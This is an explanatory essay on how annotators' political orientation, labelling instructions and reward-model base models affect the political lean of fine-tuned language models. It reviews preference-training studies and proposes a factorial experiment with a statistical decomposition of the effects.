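Researchers can separate the effects of different causes by changing the causes one at a time or in combination. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for annotators' politics in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies to prompts related to gender. All the raters had the same definitions, and the replies they rated came from the same pool of 1,761 prompt-reply pairs, so different instructions or topics can't explain the differences between groups.

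Conservatives rated the replies about 27% more emotionally aware and about 28% more sensitive than liberals did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating. Political orientation made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness. The helpfulness result is some evidence against the annotator explanation, because developers commonly ask annotators which reply is more helpful. This evidence is limited, though, because the prompts were about gender and the replies came from a single model without safety filtering.

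The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, as judged by GPT-4o mini. That difference is more than half the 0.083 increase from training on everyone's ratings. There was no similar difference in toxicity. This is good evidence that annotators' politics can affect a model when the instructions stay the same, though the scores measured writing style rather than opinions.

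Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined ratings. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, training on majority votes lowered it by 0.158, and training only on unanimous ratings lowered it by 0.039. They ran these comparisons separately from those between liberals and conservatives, so the results can't show whether majority voting, for example, widens the gap between models trained on the two groups' ratings.

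A full crossing of three factors appears in Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. The researchers trained every combination of two starting models (Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO), and tested the checkpoints. The test was about tact. In one scenario, a speaker knows how many stars out of five a listener's cake deserves and must choose one of eight comments about it. Following a psychological model of polite speech, the researchers assumed that the speaker chooses comment u with a probability proportional to

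exp(α × [ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)])

The three U terms measure how informative the comment is, how kind it is, and how clearly it shows the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The ω terms are their weights, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best comment.

The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback moved the models towards information and HH-RLHF moved them towards kindness, but the difference between Qwen and Llama lasted until the end of training. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model may matter more than the dataset or the algorithm.

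The effect of the starting model depended on the training algorithm. On a scale where 1 means projecting only honesty, PPO brought all the models to about 0.7. With DPO, Qwen came close to 1 while Llama stayed more balanced. An experiment with only one algorithm would not have shown this dependence.

The design has two weaknesses for explaining the liberal shift. Both starting models had already been through their developers' post-training, so "starting model" includes the effects of that training as well as pre-training. The reward model for PPO was also trained on parts of both datasets, which probably made the PPO runs more alike.

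The closest evidence on the combined effect of annotators and instructions comes from labelling studies that didn't train an assistant. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites a study of annotated arguments in which the differences between social groups varied widely with the guidelines. If the same is true of comparisons between chatbot replies, how much annotators' politics matter depends on the instructions.

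Evidence on the effect of instructions alone is also limited. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reports that guidelines with different levels of detail can produce different labels. It also reports that the earlier studies it reviews did not isolate the effect of a definition by holding the articles, interface and annotators constant.

### A design that would separate the causes

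A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of its factors, could separate annotators, instructions and reward models. It would have five steps:

1. Take one base model and measure its lean, concentration and refusals on each topic.
2. Recruit a mostly liberal and a mostly conservative pool of annotators, matched for age, education and country. Randomly give half of each pool brief instructions to use their own judgement, and the other half detailed rules on harm, respect and accuracy.
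3. Have each of the four resulting groups write replies to the same prompts, train an SFT version on each set of replies, and repeat the survey.
4. Have the groups compare the same pairs of responses. Train two reward models on each group's choices, one that starts from Llama and one that starts from Gemma, and score the survey options with all eight.
5. Run preference optimisation with each reward model, starting from the SFT version of the same group, and repeat the survey with the eight assistants.

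The final lean of an assistant can then be written as

L = μ + a·A + g·G + r·R + (ag)·A·G + (ar)·A·R + (gr)·G·R + (agr)·A·G·R + error

A stands for the annotator pool, G for the instructions and R for the reward model's starting model. Each equals +½ for one version and −½ for the other, so a is the average difference between assistants trained by the two pools. The coefficients would mean the following:

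| Effect | What a clear effect would mean |
|---|---|
| Annotator pool (a) | Annotators' politics originate part of the lean, even under the same instructions |
| Instructions (g) | The rules originate part of the lean, whoever applies them |
| Reward-model base (r) | The reward model's starting model contributes a lean of its own |
| Pool × instructions (ag) | The instructions determine how much annotators' politics matter |
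| Pool × reward-model base (ar) | Some starting models pick up annotators' politics more readily |
| Instructions × reward-model base (gr) | The same rule has a different political side effect in different starting models |
| All three (agr) | The influence of the instructions on annotators' politics itself depends on the starting model |

An interaction can be important even when a main effect is zero. Suppose assistants trained by the liberal pool give the liberal answer 70% of the time under brief instructions, and those trained by the conservative pool give it 50% of the time. Under detailed rules, the figures are 62% and 58%. The average is 60% under both sets of instructions, so g is zero, but the detailed rules cut the difference between the pools from 20 points to 4. Someone who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the instructions didn't matter.

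If all eight assistants moved left by about the same amount, none of the three factors would be the main cause. The remaining candidates would be things the assistants share, such as the base model, the assistant persona and the prompts. Comparing these assistants with ones whose annotators rewarded a blunt character instead of a polite one would then test the persona.

Repeating the survey after each training stage helps to locate these effects, but later results also reflect what the assistant inherited from earlier stages. Liu and colleagues note that, in their own training paths, they can't separate the latest stage's effect from earlier ones by using a single sequence of stages.

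Exchanging parts between the groups would solve this. Let L(x, y) be the lean of an assistant with SFT replies from pool x and a reward model trained on the choices of pool y, where 1 is the liberal pool and 2 the conservative one. The total effect of the pool divides into two paths:

L(1, 1) − L(2, 2) = [L(1, 2) − L(2, 2)] + [L(1, 1) − L(1, 2)]

The first bracket is the part of the difference that comes through the example replies, and the second is the part that comes through the reward model. If the four values were 70% for L(1, 1), 62% for L(1, 2), 55% for L(2, 1) and 50% for L(2, 2), then 12 of the 20 points would come through the replies and 8 through the reward model. Changing the reward model first would instead give 15 points through the replies and 5 through the reward model, so researchers should report the results for both orders.

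Researchers could use the statistical test in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which also crosses base models with datasets, though for a different purpose. The paper fits a statistical model with and without an interaction, then checks whether omitting the interaction worsens the fit by more than chance would explain. Random effects account for measurements that are related, as answers to the same survey question would be here.

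Asking thousands of survey questions can't replace repeating the training runs, since two runs with the same data may end with slightly different leans. Suppose such runs differ with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and researchers train three assistants for each of the eight combinations. The standard error would be about 1.2 points for a main effect and 2.4 for an interaction, measured as the difference between two differences, as in the example with the instructions. An interaction of 16 points would be obvious, but one of 4 points could easily be noise.

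The share of political prompts in the training data would also need to be realistic, and for InstructGPT it was probably small. An experiment with only political prompts could show that annotators' opinions can shift an assistant's opinions, but it would overstate how much they do in ordinary training.
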